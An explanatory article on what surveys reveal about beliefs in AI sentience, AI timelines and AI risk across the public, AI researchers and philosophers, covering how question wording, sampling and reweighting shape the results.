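# How gender, age, field and culture predict beliefs about machine minds and the future of AI

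## What do surveys of AI beliefs measure, and who answers them?

Over the past decade, research groups and pollsters have asked specialists in artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters and ordinary adults whether machines could have experiences, how soon machines will match human workers, and how dangerous that would be. Answers vary a great deal, and some of the variation follows gender, age, profession and country. This matters most when someone combines many answers into an aggregate estimate, such as the year by which AI researchers give machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at everything. Most of the researchers and forecasters behind such estimates are men, and they come from a fairly small set of fields and countries. Whether this skews the estimates depends partly on how large the differences between groups really are, and surveys can exaggerate or hide those differences in several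 ways.

### Three beliefs that can come apart

Beliefs about machine minds concern whether an AI system has, or could one day have, experiences that feel like something. Researchers call this sentience, consciousness or subjective experience, and their questions sometimes differ in scope. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports answers from AI researchers and the US public about AI systems. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, also covers simulated brains, but counts only minds whose capacity for welfare (for a life that can go well or badly) is at least roughly equal to a human's.

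A belief about timelines is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The best-known level is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider when HLMI would be feasible and ignore how quickly firms would adopt it.

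Surveys measure both mild and strong beliefs about AI's dangers. Pollsters often ask the public whether they are worried about AI, while Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The definition of HLMI covers tasks and costs but not experience, so a person can expect HLMI within ten years and still think the machines will feel nothing. Someone else may suspect that a chatbot already feels something but doubt that any machine will replace a surgeon. A system that escapes human control can also do damage whether or not it feels anything. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and then asked how good or bad its effects would be, so a researcher who put HLMI a century away could still give a high chance of disaster. Although 68% of respondents thought good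 outcomes more likely than bad, 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

Beliefs about AI's progress and its harms correlate within some groups, but not always in the same direction. The volunteer forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* tended to expect both rapid progress and serious risk. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The general public showed something closer to the reverse. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that members of the public expected AI to matter less by 2040 than experts did, but were also more pessimistic about its effects. Only 42% of the public foresaw a positive effect on the United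 States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

It helps to ask people separately what they expect AI to be able to do and what they think would follow if it could. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups disagreed much more about what AI would be able to do than about the consequences if it could.

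### Who the respondents are

Random-sample polls come closest to measuring what a whole country thinks. The pollster draws telephone numbers or postal addresses at random and weights the answers to match the adult population. Many pollsters now use this method to recruit a standing panel, whose members they question repeatedly. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, got answers from 5,410 of the 5,961 panel members it sampled in August 2024, a response rate of 91%. That rate does not count people who declined to join the panel.

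Opt-in online samples are cheaper. Anyone can sign up, and researchers typically set quotas so that, for example, the shares of women and of people over 65 match the census. Quotas control how many young people answer, but not which ones or how seriously they take the questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison for the data publication Our World in Data, excludes opt-in polls for this reason. It cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the same question to its random-sample panel, 3% did. An error that large in one age group could easily be mistaken for a real difference between generations.

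For their 2023 survey of AI authors, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in six leading AI venues. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered each respondent $50 and sent repeated reminders. They also kept the invitation vague about the topic to guard against nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who do not.

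Critics and defenders of the survey disagree about how well the guard worked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' argument that the survey's framing and its links to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI catastrophe, push the risk answers upward. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, offers a fairly telling check in its *FAQ*. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have joined in order to raise an alarm. The check cannot rule out a smaller bias, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a different possible bias, that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are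 optimistic about what their field can achieve.

A survey with many respondents can still be unrepresentative. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%. AI Impacts is a rival with a stake in the comparison, but the low rate is still a fair reason for caution, because a fairly small difference in who chooses to reply can change the result substantially.

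Invited expert panels survey a narrower group of people, but question them repeatedly and in detail. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel, LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its organisers put monthly questions to computer scientists, economists and technologists, and to members of the public for comparison. The organisers choose the experts, so the results depend partly on whom they consider an expert.

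Unlike the other surveys, forecasting tournaments measure how close each participant's forecasts came to what happened. People with a record of high accuracy are called superforecasters, and LEAP also surveys a group of them. Open forecasting surveys use the same format but don't select their participants, so anyone who finds the web page can answer. This probably explains why Epoch AI could describe its volunteers, while admitting some oversimplification, as junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040.

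### Raw gaps, adjusted gaps and reweighting

Suppose a pollster in an imaginary country asks 1,000 men and 1,000 women whether AI will do more good than harm. Men there use AI more than women do, and people who use it think better of it.

| | Men | Men who say "more good" | Women | Women who say "more good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI every week | 600 | 50% | 400 | 45% |
| Do not | 400 | 25% | 600 | 20% |
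| Everyone | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 30% |

The raw gap is the difference between the groups, 40% against 30%, or 10 points. Among people who use AI every week, men and women differ by only 5 points, and the same is true among people who don't. That 5-point difference is the adjusted gap, which remains after the pollster compares men and women with the same AI use. The other 5 points arise because a larger share of men use AI every week. With real data, researchers usually adjust for several traits at once, such as education, income and AI use, using regression.

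Adjusting a gender gap in opinions of AI for AI use can make the gap more or less accurate, depending on why women use AI less. If the women surveyed avoid AI because they already distrust it, their low use is a result of their opinion, and adjusting for it removes part of the difference the pollster set out to measure. If they use it less because fewer of them have jobs that call for it, the adjustment makes more sense. The survey table looks the same in either case, so deciding what to adjust for requires a judgment about causes.

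Reweighting deals with a different problem, a sample whose make-up does not match the population. Suppose the pollster surveys 900 men and 100 women at a technology conference, and they answer just as the men and women in the table do. Overall, 39% say "more good", but the right figure for a country that is half female is 35%. To recover it, the pollster weights each woman's answer by 5 and each man's by 5/9, so that both sexes count equally.

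Reweighting by gender works only if the women at the conference resemble women elsewhere. If 80 of the 100 women there use AI every week, 40% of the women say "more good", the same share as the men. The sample then shows no gender gap, and reweighting gives 40%, five points too high. This is a selection effect, because the conference attracted an unusual set of women. Weighting by AI use as well as gender would correct the error here, but a real survey may not have recorded the trait that sets its respondents apart.

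### How much wording alone moves answers

A group's answers can shift when only the framing of the question changes. This framing effect is very large for AI timelines, so it helps to know its size before reading much into a gap between groups.

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tested whether the form of a question changes researchers' forecasts. They randomly gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be that likely. They gave the other half three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and asked for the probability of HLMI by each. Someone with a settled view would give matching answers either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw responses and found that the two groups' answers didn't match. The median researcher asked for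 years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the median researcher asked for probabilities gave 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years.

Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a smooth probability curve and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for people who gave years and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave a 50% chance by 2047.

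Another change of wording made an even bigger difference. A separate random group answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this date should be close to the one for HLMI, but the combined forecast was 2116, 69 years after the HLMI forecast of 2047. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The occupations group first had to think about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also have pictured physical work in one case but not the other.

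The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski used the same answers but pooled the two questions and took the median curve where the original team took the mean, which put the even-odds year at 2073.

Answers about danger were steadier across different wordings. Grace and colleagues gave random groups three versions of the extinction question, and the median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. The 10% came from the version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The version that asked about extinction from AI by any route drew only 5%. Extinction by one route cannot be likelier than extinction by any route, so even these fairly stable answers contradict each other.

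Changing the answer scale can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave risk estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found an effect so extreme, and that a person who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That reply seems right for the median estimate, but it doesn't show how firmly anyone holds their estimate.

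Answers change again when a survey doesn't ask for numbers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on a survey that asked 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that, on the whole, researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. Both findings can be true, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more, day to day, about false information, which 86% of the respondents to Grace and colleagues thought worthy of substantial or extreme concern.

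Differences between groups can be compared with these framing effects, but a difference smaller than the framing effect can still be real if both groups answered the same question in the same survey. The wording affects both groups, so much of its effect cancels out of the comparison. Respondents who studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, for example, and that difference may be real. Its size in years still depends on the format, because a format that doubles every answer also doubles the difference between two groups. When the groups come from different surveys with different wording, the effect of wording does not cancel out, and a difference of ten or twenty years in expected arrival may reflect only the questions.

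### Five ways of asking Americans

Measures of public attitudes to AI also depend on the question. Roser compared five surveys from 2026, all with random samples of US adults. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm against 34% for good. The share with a favourable view was thus 9% or 34%, depending on the question. Ipsos offered more strongly worded options, and 17% called AI extremely bad for society while 2% called it extremely good. In all three surveys, though, negative answers outnumbered positive ones.

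In all five surveys, however, more people were negative than positive, even though the level varied by 25 points, from 9% in Pew to 34% in Quinnipiac. Differences between groups are more reliable within one survey than across surveys. Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Because Pew asked both parties the same question, the 7-point gap is decent evidence that Democrats are more worried. But that gap is much smaller than the 25-point difference between surveys, so comparing Democrats in one poll with Republicans in another would not show which party is more worried.

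A later Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This share of worried people can't be compared directly with the researchers' median of 5%, which is a probability. A researcher who gives a 5% probability may well be very concerned.

### Newer answers on timelines

The 2023 figures are now dated, and forecasts were already changing quickly when they appeared. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so no repeat with the same wording was available then.

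LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has the most detailed newer answers. In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year this happens was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

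This should be an easier target than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and tolerates higher costs, yet the experts' date is later than the 2047 of the 2023 survey. The difference may arise because the panel includes economists and policy researchers, and because the question concerned the panel's future agreement, which could lag behind the technology. Experts who had also answered nine months earlier had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, so the later date doesn't show that specialists had grown more sceptical. Questions about future agreement have already caused one misreading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the institute had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when panel members had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose that description.

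Volunteer forecasters give much earlier dates. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI among the previous year's participants, but it defines HLMI as beating humans at every cognitive task and doesn't mention physical ones. The volunteers' 2030 and the LEAP experts' 2050 come from different people using different definitions, and the published medians alone are not enough to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

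## Which members of the public think AI has, or could have, a mind?

Roughly one American adult in six says that sentient AI already exists, according to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a New York research group that studies how moral concern spreads to new kinds of beings, ran the survey in 2021, 2023 and 2024. AIMS is probably the most useful source on who holds this belief, because the institute repeated the same questions and recorded each respondent's age, gender, religion, politics and experience with AI. Each sample had between 1,099 and 1,232 adults from commercial online panels, with quotas and weights to match the census. These samples are closer to opt-in samples than to Pew's random ones, though the institute calls them nationally representative. They are also entirely American, and attitudes to robots differ between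 countries.

### How many people say yes

Respondents to the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey read a definition of sentience, "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering", and then said whether they thought any existing robots or AIs were sentient, with "not sure" as an option. The share answering yes was 18% in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021* and 19% in spring 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in between. In November and December 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

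People are more open to the idea that machines could be sentient one day. In 2023, 38% thought it possible, 38% were not sure and 24% thought it impossible. The figures were similar in late 2024, at 35%, 40% and 25%.

Other beliefs did shift after ChatGPT. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 measures from 2021 and 2023 and found nine statistically significant changes. Respondents in 2023 attributed more mind to current AI, especially the ability to think analytically. The average estimate of the chance of sentient AI within 100 years also rose, from 60% to 64%.

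Studies that let people answer on a scale find far more people willing to attribute experience to AI. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and a majority saw at least some possibility that it could. This is fairly consistent with the 17% in AIMS. A person who thinks ChatGPT might possibly feel something would probably choose "not sure" in AIMS, and "yes" and "not sure" together made up 55% of the 2024 AIMS answers.

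### What respondents mean by "sentient"

Survey respondents who are shown a definition do not always answer with it in mind, but some clearly do. In 2023 the institute gave two samples the same statements, including the word "sentient" for only one of them. Agreement that torturing robots or AIs is wrong was 76% with the word and 61% without it, and agreement that physically damaging them without their consent is wrong was 65% and 46%. The word made almost no difference to support for campaigns against exploiting AIs, where the gap was under 3 points and within sampling error. Many respondents therefore treat the capacity to feel as important, though a majority would condemn torturing a machine even without being told it can suffer.

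The AIMS index of perceived mind is harder to interpret because it averages four ratings, from 0 to 100, of how far current AIs experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and are rational. In 2021, analytic thinking averaged 63, rationality 51, and emotions and feelings 34 each, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) and the summary that Pauketat and colleagues published alongside it. Someone who rated AIs 100 on both thinking items and 0 on both feeling items would score 50, above the average of 46 for the first two waves, despite attributing no experience to them.

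A one-off supplement in mid-2023 shows the same problem in more detail. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), 1,099 adults rated large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, on fourteen capacities. A factor analysis, which finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together, grouped rationality, analytic thinking and friendliness towards humans in one cluster. Seeking power and having one's own motives and goals formed another, and feelings and emotions a third. People who say that AI "has a mind" may therefore mean that it reasons well, that it wants things, or that it feels. Only feeling comes close to the institute's definition of sentience, or to the "subjective experience" that other researchers have asked AI specialists and the public about.

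In *Do You Mind?*, Scott, Neumann and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result from a much smaller and more open-ended survey, which asked 100 people what consciousness is and whether current technologies have it. Many saw a degree of it in GPT-3, an earlier language model, and some even saw it in a robot vacuum cleaner. Their answers showed tensions between thinking and feeling, and between denying that machines are conscious and speculating about it. People who see a little consciousness in a vacuum cleaner are presumably using a looser idea of it than a philosopher would, and a sample of 100 is too small to show how common that looser idea is.

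### Five years to sentient AI

The best-known AIMS forecast, that the public expects sentient AI in five years, comes from the 2023 wave, which asked people to guess how many years it would take for robots or AIs to become sentient. Twenty per cent instead said it had already happened, and 10% said it never would.

The median of five years counts the answer that sentient AI already exists as zero years and leaves out people who said it never will. Among people who expected sentient AI in the future, the median was ten years. Five years is therefore a fair summary of the answers only if one accepts that the fifth of the public who said sentient AI already exists are right.

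The question also had no "not sure" option. When respondents had that option, 38% were unsure whether AI could ever be sentient, and 24% said it was impossible. Only 10% chose "never" here, so many of these people must have entered a number of years anyway. A forecast from someone who doubts that AI can ever be sentient is weak evidence of when they expect it to happen.

Pauketat and colleagues reported a median estimate of ten years until sentient AI in 2021 and, calculated in the same way, five years in 2023, but they did not find the fall statistically significant. The answer codes also changed. In 2021 respondents typed 0 if they thought sentient AI would never happen and −1 if it already had, and in 2023 the institute swapped the two codes. Some people in 2021 may have typed 0 to mean "now". The analysis would have counted them as saying "never" and dropped their answers, making the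 2021 median too long. Nobody knows how many people made this mistake, so the apparent fall deserves some caution.

In the 2023 supplement, the median estimates for three more milestones were two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The researchers deliberately left the terms undefined to see how people understood them. Specialists usually treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same, so the three-year difference suggests that many respondents were guessing at what the words meant. Still, the answers show that people felt advanced AI was close. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year expected a much longer wait, with even odds of HLMI only by 2047.

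### Sentience and threat

Between the first two waves, in 2021 and 2023, the share who agreed that AIs may be harmful to future generations rose from 69% to 75%, and the share who thought AIs may be harmful to them personally rose from 51% to 59%. In the supplement, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. These percentages include people who only somewhat agreed and exclude those who had no opinion.

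People in surveys also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the supplement, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down, but 37% agreed with a reversed statement opposing it. These shares add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some people agreed with both. The tendency doesn't explain the whole result, because support was still nearly twice as common as opposition. A question that didn't ask for agreement gave a similar result, with 49% calling AI development too fast and under 3% calling it too slow.

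In the AIMS survey, people who saw more mind in AI tended to fear it slightly less. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) combined the 2021 and 2023 waves and found a correlation of −0.15 between perceived mind and perceived threat. This is a weak link, since 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. In the supplement, respondents who attributed more mind to language models also tended to trust AI more, care more about how people treat it, and worry less about its risks.

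Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Supporters may fear sentient machines or may not want to create beings that can suffer, and the survey question doesn't separate these motives.

### Age

Belief that machines are already sentient differs most clearly by age. In 2023, 26% of respondents aged 18 to 35 said that some existing AI was sentient, against 11% of those aged 55 or older. The older group was more likely to say no (48% against 38%) and slightly more likely to be unsure. The sample included just over 300 younger adults, so the raw 15-point gap has a sampling error of five or six points in either direction, which is too small to explain the gap.

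Careless answering is a more serious worry. The opt-in poll on the Holocaust that Roser cites had an error among young adults about as large as this gap. If young members of the AIMS panels answered as carelessly, some of their "yes" answers would not reflect what they believe.

The 2024 wave gives some indirect evidence on whether careless answers affect these results. Pauketat and colleagues ran the survey both on their usual panels and on Prolific, a website that many academics use to recruit participants. On Prolific, 11% said that sentient AI exists, against 17% on the panels, while 41% said that it is possible, against 35%. Random clicking among three answers pulls each share towards a third, and on both questions the panels' "yes" share was closer to a third than Prolific's. But carelessness can't fully explain the difference, because more than a third of panel respondents answered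 "not sure" on each question. The Prolific sample was also more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI.

Differences between the samples also suggest that younger people see somewhat more mind in AI in general. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to the difference in perceived mind between the samples. Prolific's respondents were slightly younger, which on its own should have raised their score a little. So the age gap is probably real, but 15 points may well overstate it.

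### Gender, religion, politics and psychological traits

Pauketat and colleagues used regression on data from the 2,401 people in the 2021 and 2023 waves to find which traits predicted expectations about a future in which sentient AI is widespread. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far people in that future would exploit AIs for their labour, treat them cruelly and use them in research. They also rated how important AI welfare would be as a social issue, whether advocacy for AI rights would be necessary, and how important it would be to reduce the share of unhappy AIs. These ratings are closer to a measure of how seriously people take the idea of machines that can suffer, and don't measure whether they believe that any AI is sentient.

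The table shows the range of standardised coefficients across the six ratings. A coefficient of 0.10 means that people one standard deviation higher on a trait gave ratings one-tenth of a standard deviation higher, with the other traits held constant. The last column shows how many ratings had a statistically significant link with the trait after correcting for testing many links at once.

| Trait | Coefficient | Significant for |
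|---|---|---|
| Older age | 0.04 to 0.09 | 4 of 6 |
| Being a woman | −0.05 to 0.04 | 1 of 6 |
| Not being religious | 0.00 to 0.08 | 3 of 6 |
| More education | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0 of 6 |
| More conservative politics | −0.11 to −0.06 | 6 of 6 |
| More exposure to AI | 0.04 to 0.12 | 3 of 6 |
| Seeing more mind in current AI | 0.14 to 0.21 | 6 of 6 |
| Believing that technology has spirit | 0.03 to 0.26 | 5 of 6 |
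| Seeing human qualities in machines | 0.12 to 0.21 | 6 of 6 |

The demographic differences are small. Women rated the future importance of AI welfare 0.11 points higher than men did on the five-point scale, the only significant gender difference on any rating. Non-religious people expected crueller treatment of AIs than religious people did, by 0.20 points. Very conservative respondents scored about 0.4 points lower on AI welfare than very liberal ones, all else being equal. Education did not predict any of the ratings.

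Psychological traits predicted more than demographic ones did, and the gap was wider still for seeing a mind in current AI. The institute measured how far people see human qualities in machines with four questions, including whether the average robot has consciousness and whether a computer has a mind of its own. It measured techno-animism, the belief that technology has spirit, by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "Artificial beings contain a spirit". The correlation with perceived mind was 0.68 for seeing human qualities in machines, 0.59 for techno-animism, 0.40 for exposure to AI and −0.05 for conservative politics. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 46% for seeing human qualities in machines, 16% for exposure to AI and well under 1% for politics.

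Much of the 46% probably comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The measure of human qualities includes an item on whether the average digital simulation has emotions, and the measure of perceived mind includes one on whether current AIs experience emotions. People who say yes to one will usually say yes to the other, which doesn't explain why either belief arose. Techno-animism is a better test because a belief in spirits is a different belief, but its correlation of 0.75 with seeing human qualities in machines suggests that both scales also pick up a general readiness to agree with unusual statements.

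The regressions may also understate the importance of age and other demographic traits. Pauketat and colleagues held perceived mind constant when they estimated the effect of age. If younger people see more mind in AI and therefore care more about its welfare, the age coefficient excludes that indirect effect. This may partly explain why older people were slightly more likely in the regressions to expect AI welfare to matter, although younger people are more likely to think that sentient AI exists.

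In other AIMS analyses, which covered a different set of attitudes, demographic traits had wider effects. In the 2023 supplement, age, gender, politics, religion and exposure to AI each predicted at least five of eight measures, which included trust in AI, perceived risk and how much mind people saw in language models. In the 2021 wave, a vegan diet and exposure to AI were among the strongest predictors of moral concern for AIs, and techno-animism predicted that concern more consistently than the tendency to see human qualities in machines did. Psychological traits are thus better predictors overall, but demographic groups still differ appreciably.

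### Does using AI make people see a mind in it?

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more experience they attributed to it. In AIMS, too, people with more exposure to AI saw more mind in it. By a rough estimate from the 2024 comparison between samples, each step up the six-step exposure scale, which runs from "never" to "daily", went with about three more points out of 100 on perceived mind.

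Several explanations would fit these findings. Talking to a fluent chatbot may convince people that it has a mind. People who already suspect that it has a mind may enjoy the conversations more and so use it more. Or a trait such as youth or an interest in science fiction may lead people both to use AI and to believe it has a mind. These studies all surveyed people without controlling how much they used AI, so none of them can distinguish between the explanations.

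Pauketat and colleagues suggested in their report on the 2021 wave that stories matter more than contact. Owning an AI or robotic device predicted neither moral concern for AIs nor forecasts about them, while exposure to AI stories and information predicted five of six measures of moral concern, including perceived mind. But their exposure measure averages two questions, one about how often respondents interact with AI or robotic devices, so its effect could come from interaction as much as from stories. Owning a robot vacuum is also a poor stand-in for talking to a chatbot, which few people had done in 2021.

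If talking with AI made people believe that it is sentient, the belief should have spread as these conversations became more common. The table shows the unweighted shares of respondents in each wave.

| | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Think that sentient AI already exists | 16% | 18% | 17% |

The share of people who had talked with an AI nearly doubled, but belief that sentient AI exists hardly changed. Similarly, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with an AI, more than twice the share on the panels, but a smaller share thought that sentient AI exists. Prolific's respondents also scored 5 points lower on perceived mind, although their age, politics, exposure to AI and other recorded traits predicted a score about 2 points higher than the panels'. Something that the institute didn't measure must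 have outweighed those traits.

These comparisons are limited because many of the new users may have tried a chatbot only once or twice, while Colombatto and Fleming measured how often people used one. Contact with AI might also persuade some people that it feels and others that it doesn't, leaving the overall share unchanged. Even so, the evidence suggests that ordinary use does not strongly affect the belief that current AI is sentient. Use may have more effect on how well people think AI reasons, since perceived mind rose most in that area between 2021 and 2023. An experiment could test both possibilities by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for several weeks and asking participants separately about AI's thinking and feeling before and after.

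## Do AI researchers, philosophers and consciousness scientists agree about machine minds?

Most specialists doubt that AI systems from 2024 or earlier had any experiences. Their opinions about future machines vary much more, both between and within fields. Four surveys allow a rough comparison of AI researchers, philosophers, people who attend consciousness conferences, and a panel of people who study or forecast "digital minds". Only the AI researchers answered the same questions at the same time as a sample of the public, so that comparison is the most reliable one to start with.

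### AI researchers and the US public

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues emailed a survey to about 9,400 authors from six leading AI venues in May 2024. They told recipients only that the survey was about AI, and 582 people (6.2%) answered. They also surveyed 825 US adults through Prolific, whose users know more about AI than the people on the Sentience Institute's usual panels. Both groups read that an AI system with subjective experience would have an internal experience from its own point of view. As in the survey by Grace and colleagues, half of each group then gave the probability that such systems would exist by fixed dates (here 2024, 2034 and 2100), and the other half gave dates for fixed probabilities.

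The researchers' and the public's forecasts were close. The median researcher gave a 1% chance for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, while the median member of the public gave 5%, 30% and 60%. In the other format, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. Researchers differed far more among themselves than from the public. For 2100, about a quarter of them gave 30% or less, and about a quarter gave 95% or more.

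Researchers and the public differed most clearly on whether AI will ever have subjective experience. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that it never will, and the median member of the public gave 25%. The averages were 29% and 37%, and their margins of error did not overlap, unlike those for each of the three forecasts for specific dates. A quarter of the public put the chance of "never" at 70% or more.

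Researchers and the public differed more about feelings. Earlier in the survey, respondents picked the first year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have each of eight mental capacities. For subjective experience, 12% of researchers and 24% of the public chose "never". For positive and negative states such as pleasure and pain, the shares were 21% and 47%, and for emotions 26% and 52%. But a larger share of the public than of researchers said that AI was already intelligent (59% against 40%), so the public's doubts seem to be mainly about feeling.

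Researchers were also more sceptical when a question focused on pain. Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of them about AI systems able to experience pain and suffering, and they gave a median 40% chance that such a system would exist by 2100. That is 30 points below the figure for subjective experience, even though the definition of subjective experience also mentioned pain. The drop is three times the 10-point gap between researchers and the public.

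Age, gender, religiosity and politics did not significantly predict either group's forecasts. The evidence on gender is weak for researchers, because only 52 of those who reported their gender were women, about 10%. Researchers who used generative AI more often expected it to have subjective experience sooner. The median year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2043 among those who used generative AI more than once a day and 2050 among weekly users. It was 2088 among those who had tried it once or twice and stopped, though this group had only 27 people. As with the public's use of chatbots, it is unclear whether use affects beliefs or beliefs affect use. The public's forecasts in this survey showed no such link.

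AI researchers and the public both overestimated how likely AI researchers think it is that AI will have subjective experience by 2034. The median guess in each group was 50%, but the actual figure was 25%. The groups disagreed more about policy. Among the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate AI with subjective experience now, compared with 41% of researchers, and 31% wanted a ban, compared with 15% of researchers.

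### Philosophers

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey polled academic philosophers on a hundred topics in their field. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports 1,785 respondents, 23% of those invited. About 1,100 of them answered a question on which kinds of thing include some conscious members. The options included adult humans, cats, fish, flies, plants, particles, and current and future AI systems.

Among philosophers surveyed two years before ChatGPT came out, 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. They were judging much weaker systems than today's. For future AI systems, 39% were in favour and 27% against, and the rest took neither side. Slightly fewer philosophers thought flies were conscious (35%), and far more thought fish were (65%).

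The survey gives only indirect evidence on gender and specialism. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology, which include philosophy of mind, were more likely to respond. The organisers corrected for this by reweighting a randomly chosen group of about 300 who had to answer the question. The share accepting consciousness in future AI fell from 38% to 35%, and the share for current AI rose from 3.3% to 3.9%. (These percentages count people who skipped the question, so they differ slightly from those above.) The over-represented philosophers were therefore probably a little more open to future machine consciousness than the rest. But the correction combines gender with specialism, so its effect can't be attributed to either one, and it doesn't cover age. A 3-point change in a group of 300 could also be chance.

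Before the survey began, Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, invited Metaculus users to predict the philosophers' result for future AI. The 59 participants' combined forecast was 53%, 14 points too high. AI researchers also overestimated how widely their colleagues accept the idea.

### Consciousness scientists and the digital-minds panel

The main survey of consciousness researchers is older still. Francken and colleagues questioned people from several disciplines at a consciousness conference in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in 2022. According to Dreksler and colleagues' summary, two-thirds of respondents believed that current or future machines, such as robots, could have consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues list no later survey of this group in their November 2026 revision, and call for new surveys of neuroscientists, philosophers of mind and other consciousness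 experts. The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't show how these researchers reacted to modern chatbots.

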